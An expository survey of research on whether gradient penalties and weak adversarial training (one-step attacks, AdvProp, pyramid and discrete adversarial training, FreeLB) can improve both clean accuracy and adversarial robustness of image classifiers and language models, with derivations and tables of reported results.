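A gradient penalty can imitate a weak adversary. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced it in 1991 to make networks more accurate on new data, long before adversarial examples were a concern. The gradient also determines how much an attacker can raise the loss with a small step, so the same penalty might improve both clean and robust accuracy. Finlay, Calder and colleagues reported that it improved both in a CIFAR-10 network in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (2018).

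### From a one-step attack to a penalty

Let L(x) be the loss on an image x, with the label and the network's weights held fixed. For a small perturbation δ,

$$L(x+\delta) = L(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla L(x) + O(\|\delta\|^2).$$

If δ is small enough to ignore the last term, the best attack maximises δ·∇L(x). Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, this is the fast gradient sign method, which raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, the best attack points along the gradient and raises the loss by ε times the gradient's length.

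| Budget | Best single step | Increase in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε sign(∇L) | ε‖∇L‖₁ |
| ℓ2 | ε∇L / ‖∇L‖₂ | ε‖∇L‖₂ |

The norm in the last column is the *dual* of the norm that limits the attack:

$$\|g\|_* = \max_{\|d\|\le 1} d\cdot g .$$

One-step adversarial training minimises the average loss on the perturbed images, which to first order is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x)\big] + \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla L(x)\|_*\big].$$

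It is therefore ordinary training plus a gradient penalty of strength ε. The ℓ1 term that Goodfellow and colleagues derived for logistic regression is a special case.

The choice of norm matters more for images than the table suggests. If all 3,072 components of the gradient for a CIFAR-10 image have the same magnitude, the gradient's ℓ1 norm is about 55 times its ℓ2 norm. A network can thus have a small ℓ2 gradient norm and still be vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks.

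Training with the penalty requires the gradient of a gradient, which is slow to compute exactly. Finlay and colleagues instead measured the loss at x and at a point 0.001 away in the attack direction, and divided the difference by 0.001. In some networks they also penalised the largest gradient in each batch, with weight λ. The largest gradient over all possible inputs is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, so the batch maximum is a rough estimate of it.

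### How far an attacker has to go

The same expansion gives an estimate of the smallest perturbation that fools the network. Let L₀ be the lowest loss at which the network misclassifies the image. An attacker has to raise the loss from L(x) to L₀, and each unit of distance raises it by about the dual norm of the gradient, so the distance is roughly

$$\epsilon(x) \approx \frac{L_0 - L(x)}{\|\nabla L(x)\|_*}.$$

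Halving the gradient doubles the distance only if the margin in the numerator stays the same. A network can reduce its gradient without becoming more robust by dividing all its output scores by a large constant. This changes neither its predicted labels nor the perturbations that fool it. The gradient shrinks, but so does the margin, because the predicted probabilities become nearly equal.

The estimate also assumes that the loss keeps rising at the rate it has at the image itself. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, corrected for this with a term ω(ε), the most by which the true loss can exceed its linear approximation within a distance ε. No perturbation smaller than ε can fool the network if

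$$\frac{L_0 - L(x) - \omega(\epsilon)}{\|\nabla L(x)\|_*} \ge \epsilon .$$

A robust network therefore needs a large margin, a small gradient and a loss that does not curve upwards sharply near the image. The third requirement is the hardest to verify because nobody can compute ω exactly for a large network. Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling, and their estimates were sometimes too low. For one CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, their formula gave an upper bound of 55.3% on the error, but their attacks produced an error of 58.7%.

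### Why a small penalty might cost little

Finlay and colleagues proved a simple lemma about the training loss. Let f⁰ be the function that minimises the training loss L, let R be a penalty that is never negative, and let f^λ minimise L + λR. Then

$$L(f^\lambda) \;\le\; L(f^\lambda) + \lambda R(f^\lambda) \;\le\; L(f^0) + \lambda R(f^0).$$

The first step holds because R is never negative, and the second because f^λ minimises the penalised loss. The training loss therefore rises by at most λR(f⁰), which is proportional to λ. Their unpenalised CIFAR-10 network had an average gradient length of 1.90 on test images. If the average were the same on training images, a penalty with weight 0.01 would raise the training loss by at most 0.019.

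The lemma covers only the penalty's effect on the fit to the training set, and it holds for any penalty, even a useless one that equals 0 for constant functions and 1 for all others. For results on new images to improve, the penalty has to favour functions that generalise well among the many that fit the training data. Smoothness may help because a new image often resembles a training image with the same label, and a function that changes slowly between them will usually classify both alike. In a synthetic example with 10% of the labels wrong, the smoothed solution corrected the errors, whereas a function that fitted every label would have reproduced them.

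The gap between classes that Yang and colleagues measured in ℓ∞ distance also exists in ℓ2 distance. Finlay and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are about 2.7 apart. Their unpenalised network typically changed its prediction after a perturbation of 0.09, so it was far more sensitive than it needed to be to fit the training labels.

They also have a theorem about generalisation, but it gives little reason to expect higher accuracy. It proves that functions trained with a Lipschitz penalty approach a limit as the number of images n grows, at a rate that does not depend on the number of layers. The error bound shrinks in proportion to

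$$\Big(\frac{\ln n}{n}\Big)^{1/(m+2)},$$

where m is the number of dimensions along which the images really vary. With m = 35, the estimate for CIFAR-10 that Javanmard and Mehrabi cite, this factor is 0.80 for 50,000 images and 0.75 for 500,000. The limit is also the best *penalised* function, which may be less accurate than the best unpenalised one. The case for better clean accuracy has to rest on experiments.

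### Finlay and colleagues' networks

Finlay and colleagues trained versions of a ResNeXt, a relative of ResNet, on CIFAR-10. All used standard data augmentation and cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image. The table gives clean error, the median ℓ2 distance needed to fool the network, and error under two attack budgets. ε is the weight on the average gradient, and λ is the weight on the largest.

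| Training | Clean error | Median ℓ2 distance | Error at ℓ2 0.1 | Error at ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.07% | 0.09 | 53.98% | 100% |
| One-step adversarial training | 3.87% | 0.19 | 23.26% | 92.74% |
| ℓ2 penalty, ε = 0.01 | 3.58% | 0.30 | 13.54% | 98.34% |
| ε = 0.01, λ = 0.1 | 4.13% | 0.31 | 12.52% | 98.10% |
| ε = 0.1, λ = 0.1 | 5.37% | 0.48 | 10.31% | 91.6% |
| ε = 0.1, λ = 1 | 5.98% | 0.52 | 10.95% | 93.7% |

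The third row shows the gain in both accuracy and robustness over a standard network of the same design. With the mild penalty, clean error fell by about half a point and the median fooling distance more than tripled. One-step adversarial training, which is the ℓ1 form of the penalty, also improved both. The mild penalty's gain in clean accuracy amounts to 49 more correctly classified test images out of 10,000, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs.

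Adding a small penalty on the largest gradient eliminated the improvement in clean error. It reduced the largest gradient on the test set from 32.13 to 4.10, but the median distance hardly changed, so extreme gradients at a few images apparently have little effect on typical robustness. Raising ε to 0.1 increased the distance but also raised clean error above that of the unpenalised network. Against very small perturbations, the strongest setting was slightly worse than the one before it, because the additional mistakes on clean images outweighed the extra protection.

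These networks are robust only to small perturbations. An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 is a fifth of the RobustBench budget. At the ℓ∞ benchmark budget, every network in the table fails on more than 90% of images, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fails on about 54%. The mild penalty therefore improves both clean and robust accuracy only when robustness is measured against much weaker attacks than the usual benchmark uses.

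The results also allow a check on the distance estimate. With the mild penalty, the average gradient fell by a factor of 3.2 and the median distance rose by a factor of 3.3, as the formula predicts. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the gradient was only 1.6 times smaller than without a penalty, but the distance was 5.3 times larger. A likely reason is the shape of the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient is

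$$\nabla L(x) = \sum_i \big(p_i - 1[i=y]\big)\,\nabla z_i(x),$$

where zᵢ is the network's score for class i and pᵢ the probability it assigns. When the network is almost certain of the right label, every bracket is close to zero and so is the gradient, even if the loss climbs steeply a short distance away. A less confident network can have a larger gradient at the image and still be harder to fool.

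The gain in clean accuracy did not recur on CIFAR-100, where Finlay and colleagues used a wider ResNeXt with ε = 0.01 and, in the last row of the table, λ = 0.1.

| Training | Clean error | Median ℓ2 distance | Error at ℓ∞ 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.24% | 0.047 | 81.52% |
| One-step adversarial training | 22.06% | 0.088 | 63.71% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 21.57% | 0.086 | 61.72% |
| ℓ2 penalty and largest gradient | 21.73% | 0.112 | 55.92% |

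On CIFAR-100, every penalised network was more robust and slightly less accurate. This is some evidence against the idea that smoothness compensates for scarce data, because CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10. But the same ε initially gave the penalty more weight in the loss on CIFAR-100, because the unpenalised network's average gradient was 2.7 times larger there. A smaller ε might have improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 too, but the paper reports no such run.

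### A stronger penalty in 2019

A year later, Finlay and Oberman penalised the square of the gradient norm. This form arises if the attacker can make a perturbation of any size but incurs a penalty that grows with the square of its length. Squaring the norm penalises large gradients more and small ones less.

On CIFAR-10, even their weaker setting, λ = 0.1, raised clean error from 4.36% to 6.45% in the version for ℓ∞ attacks and to 8.03% in the one for ℓ2 attacks. These runs don't contradict the 2018 result, because the penalty was much stronger. The ℓ2 version at λ = 0.1 gave a mean fooling distance of 0.63, about five times the unpenalised network's, whereas the 2018 gain in clean accuracy came at about three times the baseline distance.

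Adversarial training with a weak adversary worked better than the ℓ∞ gradient penalty in this comparison. Training at 2/255 gave 6.17% clean error, 16.80% error at 2/255 and 53.90% at 8/255, compared with 6.45%, 24.92% and 70.41% for the penalty with λ = 0.1. But the penalty trained in about half the time.

### Yang and colleagues' comparison

Yang and colleagues included two smoothness penalties in their 2020 study of separated classes. One was Finlay and Oberman's squared gradient penalty. The other, local-linearity regularisation, targets the curvature that the gradient penalty ignores. For each image it searches the budget for the point where the loss departs most from its linear approximation,

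$$\gamma(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta\cdot\nabla L(x)\big|,$$

and penalises that departure. A second term penalises the change in loss that the gradient predicts at the same point.

The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under the stronger of their two attacks, which targets each wrong class in turn. The ℓ∞ budgets are the usual ones, listed earlier with the distances between classes.

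| Data set | Standard | Gradient penalty | Local linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 99.20% / 47.30% | 99.29% / 89.99% | 99.43% / 90.49% |
| MNIST, larger network | 99.51% / 81.35% | 99.55% / 92.93% | 99.57% / 93.76% |
| SVHN | 95.85% / 1.06% | 87.80% / 14.59% | 95.48% / 20.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.81% / 0.00% | 80.74% / 19.15% | 91.44% / 14.58% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 93.47% / 4.21% | 88.51% / 60.61% | 93.44% / 50.21% |

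On MNIST, each penalty improved clean and robust accuracy over the standard network, at both network sizes. The robust gains are large, but the penalised networks classified only 4 to 23 more clean test images correctly, and Yang and colleagues trained each network just once.

On Restricted ImageNet, local linearity regularisation raised robust accuracy by 46 points, while clean accuracy fell by 0.03 points, or about three of 10,150 images. Robustness therefore improved with almost no loss of clean accuracy, although this is not a gain in both. The task is fairly easy, with nine broad classes, images 64 pixels wide and an attack budget of just over one brightness step. Adversarial training reached 81.91% robust accuracy on the same task and lost about three points of clean accuracy.

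On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty lowered clean test accuracy by 13 points. It was clearly not mild, since training accuracy also fell, from 100% to 94.9%. Local linearity regularisation left training accuracy at 100% and lowered clean test accuracy by 2.4 points. But its robust accuracy fell from 22.05% under ten-step PGD to 14.58% under the stronger attack, so part of its apparent robustness came from the weakness of the first attack.

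Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker robustness of these two methods to insufficient smoothness, but their CIFAR-10 measurements don't support this for the gradient penalty. They estimated how fast each network's output can change within the perturbation budget at 28.5 for the gradient penalty, 26.2 for adversarial training and 425.7 for the standard network. The first two networks were about equally smooth, yet the adversarially trained one had more than twice the robust accuracy and also higher clean accuracy. A network needs a wide margin as well as a smooth output, and training on perturbed images promotes both.

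### Penalising the outputs instead of the loss

A network that confidently classifies an image correctly can satisfy a penalty on the loss gradient without having smooth scores, because the cross-entropy gradient multiplies each score's gradient by the difference between the predicted probability and the label, which is then close to zero. A Jacobian penalty avoids this by acting directly on the Jacobian, the table of the scores' gradients with one row per class. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, reduced the computation by drawing one class at random for each image and penalising the squares of that score's gradients.

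They trained a 44-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at several penalty strengths, ψ. They summarise robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation size, counting only the part above chance accuracy. The last column gives the ℓ2 perturbation at which accuracy falls to chance, calculated from this area on the assumption that the curve is roughly a straight line.

| Strength ψ | Clean accuracy | Robustness area | ℓ2 size at which accuracy reaches chance |
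|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2% | 0.0013 | 0.18 |
| 0.55 | 92.5% | 0.0022 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 92.4% | 0.0039 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 90.2% | 0.0059 | 0.82 |
| 220 | 84.5% | 0.0083 | 1.24 |

At ψ = 4, robustness tripled and clean accuracy did not fall. The clean accuracy gains of 0.3 and 0.2 points are about the size of the variation between runs (standard deviation 0.2), so the safe conclusion is that a mild Jacobian penalty improved robustness without reducing clean accuracy. This agrees well with Finlay and colleagues' results at mild settings, despite the different penalty and network. However, Woods and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, which can overstate the robustness of a network whose training suppresses gradients. Finlay and colleagues also ran the Boundary attack, which uses no gradients.

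Penalties on curvature alone have performed less well. In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) compared several methods on BlockMNIST, where each image contains a digit and a meaningless block above or below it. They measured robustness with 20-step PGD.

| Training | Clean | Robust, ℓ2 | Robust, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
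| Standard | 99.12% | 73.57% | 0.00% |
| Curvature (Hessian) penalty | 98.48% | 80.06% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 94.56% | 83.46% | 21.14% |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 98.97% | 92.75% | 28.05% |

Penalising the Hessian, which contains the second derivatives, reduces the curvature but not the slope. This gave some protection against the ℓ2 attack but none against the ℓ∞ attack. Both penalties lowered clean accuracy, and adversarial training did better than either on every measure.

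Yang, Akhtar and colleagues argue that gradient penalties are limited because they smooth only the score of the labelled class, so features that affect other classes can remain unstable. This is a fair objection to a penalty on a single score. It applies less to a penalty on the loss gradient, which contains the scores of all the classes, and it does not apply to the random draws of Woods and colleagues, which eventually cover every class. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues instead smooth a combination of all the scores. Their method was more robust than the gradient penalty, with 85.41% and 29.36%, but its clean accuracy was lower still, at 93.05%.

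### ImageNet and transformers

Finlay and Oberman tried the squared ℓ2 penalty on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They counted an answer as wrong only if the right label was not among the network's five best guesses. With λ = 0.1, error at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 fell from 90.21% to 70.56%, but clean error rose from 6.94% to 7.66%. With λ = 1, error at the same budget fell to 52.79% and clean error rose to 10.26%.

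More recent work has applied the penalty to transformers at full strength. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, whose Swin-L appears on RobustBench, also trained the smaller Swin-B with the ℓ1 penalty from the derivation above. They set ε to the benchmark budget of 4/255 and gave the penalty one and a half times the weight of the ordinary loss. AutoAttack gave these results:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
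|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalised network was trained only on unperturbed images, yet its accuracy came within about half a point of adversarial training at 1/255 and within five points at 4/255. It was also slightly more accurate on clean images, and each training step took 63% as long as a step of adversarial training. This is strong evidence that the gradient on ordinary images accounts for most of what adversarial training achieves. However, clean accuracy was more than six points lower than with standard training, so the result is not evidence that the penalty improves both accuracy and robustness.

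Noise experiments on ImageNet transformers give only indirect evidence about mild smoothing. Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that training on images with added Gaussian noise is roughly equivalent to training with a squared ℓ2 gradient penalty. *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* (2025) reports that such noise markedly lowered the clean accuracy of a very small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, but raised that of the larger ViT-Base. This suggests that larger networks can tolerate more smoothing, but the experiment measured accuracy only on clean images.

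*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) regularises the attributions, which are estimates of how much each part of an image contributes to the answer. On ViT-B, this gave the highest clean accuracy of the methods compared, 82.58%, and the lowest errors on cropped, rotated and rescaled images. These geometric changes occur naturally in photographs, and a gain on them does not imply a gain against an attacker. Clean accuracy fell by 0.12 points on ResNet-50 and 0.30 points on ConvNeXt-B.

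Activation functions may explain part of the loss of clean accuracy in older experiments. ReLU, a common choice, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope jumps at zero, so the gradient at an image can be small but change abruptly a short step away. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained ResNet-50s that differed only in their activation function. With the full-strength penalty, the ReLU version reached only 16.94% clean and 6.82% robust accuracy, while a version with GeLU, a smooth alternative, reached 60.34% and 30.00%. Under adversarial training, the choice changed robust accuracy by only about one percentage point.

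Woods and colleagues had seen a similar effect on CIFAR-10. At a very high penalty strength, replacing ReLU with a smoothed version raised clean accuracy from 56.5% to 78.0% and also increased robustness. Finlay and Oberman used ReLU throughout, so their penalty might have reduced clean accuracy less with a smooth activation. The benefit of smoothing is probably smaller at mild strengths, where ReLU networks train without difficulty.

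## The case that weak adversarial examples improve both

One-step adversarial training is, to first order, a gradient penalty, so weak adversarial examples might help in the same way. Researchers who use them to improve accuracy usually treat them as data augmentation, adding perturbed copies to the clean training images as others add shifted or mirrored ones. "Weak" can mean a small perturbation budget, a single-step attack or a small share of perturbed images, and some of these methods are weak in only one of these respects. Some make networks more resistant to worst-case perturbations, while others only help them handle blurred photographs or reworded text.

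### Handwritten digits

Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean MNIST images and the loss on copies perturbed by the fast gradient sign method:

$$\tfrac12 L(\theta,x,y) + \tfrac12 L\big(\theta,\; x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big)$$

Their smaller network already used dropout, and the perturbed copies reduced its clean error from 0.94% to 0.84%, or by ten test images. The larger network's error fell from 1.14% to an average of 0.782% over five runs with different random seeds. Four runs ended at 0.77% and one at 0.83%, so a lucky seed is an unlikely explanation. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, repeated the comparison with their own network and got almost the same result, with adversarial examples reducing the error from 1.11% to 0.79%.

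Robustness depended on the direction of the perturbation. Networks trained on images with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of one-step adversarial images, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training.

The attack was weak only because it took a single step. Its budget of ε = 0.25 let each pixel move by a quarter of the range from black to white. People can still read the digits because almost every MNIST pixel is close to one extreme or the other. The gain in robustness holds only for this single-step attack.

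### Virtual adversarial training

Goodfellow's method needs the correct label to decide which way to push an image. Miyato and colleagues removed this requirement by comparing the network's prediction with its own prediction on a perturbed copy. For each image x, the penalty is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\,|\,x,\hat\theta)\,\|\,p(y\,|\,x+r,\theta)\big),$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the current value of the weights, held fixed, and r is the perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε that changes the prediction most. Training minimises the ordinary loss on labelled images plus the average penalty over all images, labelled or not. TRADES later used nearly the same penalty, but with a multi-step attack.

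The divergence has its minimum value of zero at r = 0, so its gradient there is zero and can't be used to find the worst direction. Near that point, the divergence is approximately ½rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives, and the worst direction is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. Miyato and colleagues approximated this eigenvector by taking a tiny step in a random direction and computing the gradient there, which they then rescaled to length ε to get r. Repeating the process brought no further improvement. For small ε, the penalty is about ½ε² times the largest eigenvalue. Random noise instead penalises the sum of all the eigenvalues, so it also smooths directions in which the network is already stable.

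The table gives clean test errors. In the last three rows, the networks trained on all the images but had labels for only a few.

| Data set and labels | No penalty | Random noise | Virtual adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| MNIST, 100 | not reported | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | not reported | 8.41% | 6.83% |
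| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | not reported | 18.56% | 14.87% |

With all the CIFAR-10 labels, clean accuracy rose by 0.86 points, while repeated runs varied by less than 0.1 points. This is much firmer evidence of a clean gain than most experiments in this dispute provide. However, Miyato and colleagues chose a mediocre baseline network so that any gain would come from the regulariser. The best networks of the time had already reached errors of 4.62% and 3.46% on CIFAR-10 without the penalty.

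An intuitive explanation for the gain with few labels is that the network must give similar answers to an image and its close neighbours. This spreads labels from the labelled images through clusters of similar unlabelled ones and moves the decision boundary into the gaps between clusters.

Robustness improved too, but only against the attack used in training. On CIFAR-10, perturbations of ℓ2 length around 1 fooled the penalised network much less often than the ordinary one. Miyato and colleagues did not test a multi-step attack. They also found that, with few CIFAR-10 labels, the ε that gave the best clean accuracy produced images "on the verge of total corruption", so a perturbation can improve accuracy even when it is visible.

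### A few adversarial images in each ImageNet batch

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the approach to ImageNet with Inception v3. They replaced some of the 32 images in each training batch with adversarial versions. Their attack took one step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, with a random limit of up to 16 brightness levels on the change to each pixel. The adversarial images counted for less in the loss, with a weight of 0.3.

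| Adversarial images per batch | Clean | One-step attack, ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 71.7% | 71.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 72.6% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 76.1% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.1% | 75.9% |

With four adversarial images per batch, accuracy under the one-step attack at ε = 4 rose from 27.7% to 71.3%, and clean accuracy from 78.2% to 78.3%. The network seemed far more robust, but the gain in clean accuracy is about 50 of 50,000 validation images, which is within sampling error.

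That robustness largely disappears under stronger attacks. Kurakin and colleagues tested a network trained with their usual 16 adversarial images per batch against two multi-step attacks at ε = 4. Accuracy rose only from 5.5% to 7.5% against one attack and fell from 28.1% to 25.2% against the other. In the table, accuracy with 16 adversarial images rises as the budget grows from 2 to 8. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the one-step attack must be missing worse perturbations.

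They also discovered *label leaking*, in which a network learns to infer the correct label from the adversarial perturbation. This can happen with the fast gradient sign method because it uses the correct label to construct the perturbation. One network trained with this method scored 87.6% on adversarial images at ε = 4 but only 76.6% on clean ones. The effect vanished with multi-step attacks and with one-step attacks that did not use the correct label.

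Kurakin and colleagues offer an explanation for why MNIST networks gained clean accuracy and their ImageNet networks did not. A network that fits its training set too closely benefits from any extra regulariser. ImageNet networks of the time still made many errors on their training images, so another regulariser could raise training error by more than it narrowed the gap between training and test error. In their experiments, reducing weight decay lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, whereas removing dropout or label smoothing (training towards slightly uncertain labels) lowered clean accuracy but raised accuracy under attack.

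### Separate statistics for clean and adversarial images

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, blamed a different part of the network, batch normalisation, which many image networks use to shift and rescale each internal feature according to its mean and variance over the current batch. This works poorly if the batch contains two kinds of image. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and mean 2 and variance 1 on adversarial ones. An equal mixture has mean 1 and variance 2. After normalisation, the clean images have mean −0.71 and variance 0.5 instead of 0 and 1, so later layers receive distorted inputs.

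Their method, AdvProp, keeps two sets of normalisation layers and shares all the other weights:

1. Attack a batch of clean images with PGD, using the auxiliary normalisation layers.
2. Compute the loss on the clean images with the main normalisation layers.
3. Compute the loss on the adversarial images with the auxiliary layers.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the sum of the two losses.

The auxiliary layers are not needed after training. The table compares clean ImageNet accuracy under three kinds of training, with a budget of 4/255. EfficientNet is a family of networks ranging from the small B0 to the large B7.

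| Network | Clean images only | Mixture, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

For the ResNets, separate normalisation turned a loss of accuracy into a gain. For EfficientNet-B7 it added only 0.1 points, because the plain mixture was already more accurate than standard training. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger networks can represent clean and adversarial images together. They also note that earlier failures on ImageNet involved weaker networks and perturbation budgets of up to 16/255. Mixed statistics are therefore an important cause of lost accuracy in some networks but not all.

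Smaller networks did better with weaker attacks. B0 lost a little accuracy with AdvProp at 4/255 but reached 77.6% at 1/255, while B7 improved from 85.0% at 1/255 to 85.2% at 4/255 and 85.3% at 6/255. This fits the overfitting explanation, because larger networks can overfit more and so can benefit more from a regulariser.

Robustness improved on corrupted and unusual pictures. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, B7's corruption error fell from 59.4 to 52.9. Its accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, and from 21.8% to 26.6% on images with altered textures. Xie and colleagues did not measure accuracy under attack, and there is little reason to expect it to be high, because the network learns to classify adversarial images only through the auxiliary layers, which it doesn't use after training.

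AdvProp also takes a lot of compute, since every batch requires a multi-step attack. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that cutting AdvProp to 15 passes through the training set, to match the compute of ordinary training, reduced accuracy to 66.8%. The paper's own version instead simplifies the compute-heavy parts of the method.

### Vision transformers

AdvProp does not carry over directly to vision transformers because they have no batch normalisation. In *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022) found that another mismatch, in dropout, mattered for these models. Researchers usually switch dropout off for adversarial images and leave it on for clean ones, so adversarial images train the whole network while each clean image trains only part of it. Herrmann and colleagues used the same dropout pattern for both.

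They also changed the attack to alter whole blocks of pixels as well as single pixels. It can change 16 × 16 blocks by up to 10 times as much as a single pixel, and 32 × 32 blocks by up to 20 times as much. Changes to blocks resemble uneven lighting and can be large without hiding the object. The results below are for ViT-B on ImageNet.

| Added to standard training | Clean accuracy | Corruption error (lower is better) | Accuracy on sketches |
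|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.92% | 52.46 | 29.08% |
| Random pixel noise | 79.72% | 52.83 | 29.26% |
| Pixel attack, no dropout | 79.35% | 51.45 | 35.77% |
| Pixel attack, matched dropout | 80.42% | 47.68 | 34.40% |
| Pyramid attack, no dropout | 79.43% | 54.70 | 40.25% |
| Pyramid attack, matched dropout | 81.71% | 44.99 | 36.77% |

With either attack, matching the dropout turned a small loss of clean accuracy into a gain, so an apparent trade-off can come from a detail of the training procedure. Extra computation does not explain the gain, because Herrmann and colleagues found that training the standard network for longer didn't improve it. The benefit does not depend on a small data set either, since the pyramid attack still raised clean accuracy from 84.42% to 85.35% with pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21K.

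In ViT-Ti, a smaller transformer, whether the pixel attack helped or hurt clean accuracy depended on how much regularisation the network already had. With light random augmentation, such as small rotations and colour changes, the attack raised clean accuracy from 63.58% to 64.66%. With heavier augmentation, it lowered accuracy from 64.27% to 62.78%. The pyramid attack helped in both cases.

Herrmann and colleagues state that they do not consider robustness to adversarial attacks, so their gains too are on clean, corrupted and unusual images. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) reports a similar gain on clean images using one perturbation shared by all images, with training up to 70% faster.

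### Adversarial images that resemble real ones

If adversarial images hurt accuracy because they differ too much from real ones, an attack that produces realistic images should do less harm. In *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this with an image generator that represents each picture as a grid of entries from a fixed codebook, like words from a vocabulary. They perturbed each picture to raise the classifier's loss, converted it into codebook entries and trained the classifier on the picture rebuilt from those entries. The rebuilt images had feature statistics much closer to those of clean images than ordinary adversarial images did.

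| Network | Clean, before and after | One-step attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% → 76.52% | 12.19% → 30.66% |
| ViT-B | 79.91% → 81.46% | 44.32% → 51.82% |
| ViT-H, with prior training on hidden image parts | 86.90% → 87.02% | 60.16% → 63.77% |

Unlike the AdvProp and pyramid experiments, these also measured accuracy under attack, which improved along with clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues report an improvement under AutoAttack too, which makes this one of the better candidates for a joint gain on ImageNet. The ResNet-50's clean gain is unconvincing, though, because the ResNet-50 of Xie and colleagues reached 76.7% with standard training alone. The ViT-B's gain is four times as large, but the adversarial perturbation may not explain all of it, because networks trained on rebuilt images with no perturbation also had high clean accuracy, though the lowest robustness.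 A stronger perturbation made the ResNet-50 more robust but less accurate on clean images.

Mao and colleagues also trained the same ViT-B with AdvProp. Its clean accuracy fell to 79.54%, but its accuracy under the one-step attack jumped to 72.38%. Label leaking could explain much of that jump, since Herrmann and colleagues saw severe leaking in vision transformers when the attack used the correct label.

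Yi, Lai and Li (2026), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, give a geometric version of the same idea. Real images occupy a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible pixel values. For CIFAR-10, they found that adversarial perturbations leave this surface at an average angle of 74°, so only about a quarter of a typical perturbation's length runs along it. They argue that perturbations pointing away from the surface distort the decision boundary without teaching the network anything about real images. Their method perturbs the half of each batch whose perturbations run furthest along the surface and leaves the other half clean.

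Yi and colleagues report higher clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training with no loss of robustness, but this is not a gain over standard training. Some of the improvement in clean accuracy could come simply from perturbing fewer images. In Kurakin's experiment, which did not use geometry, cutting the adversarial images per batch from 32 to 16 raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

### Language models

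Text consists of separate words, so an attacker can't change it by a tiny amount. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) distinguishes two ways to deal with this. *Discrete* adversarial training replaces words or characters in the text. *Continuous* adversarial training perturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. A perturbed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word.

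FreeLB, from Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, is a continuous method for fine-tuning, the stage at which a pre-trained language model learns a particular task:

1. Add a small random perturbation to the embeddings of a batch of sentences.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to both the perturbation and the model's weights.
3. Save the weight gradient and move the perturbation in the direction that raises the loss, keeping it within the budget.
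4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then update the weights once with the average of the saved gradients.

PGD training discards the weight gradients from the intermediate steps. FreeLB uses them, so the model learns from perturbations of several strengths with almost no extra computation. Like Herrmann and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues kept the dropout pattern fixed, in their case across the steps of the attack.

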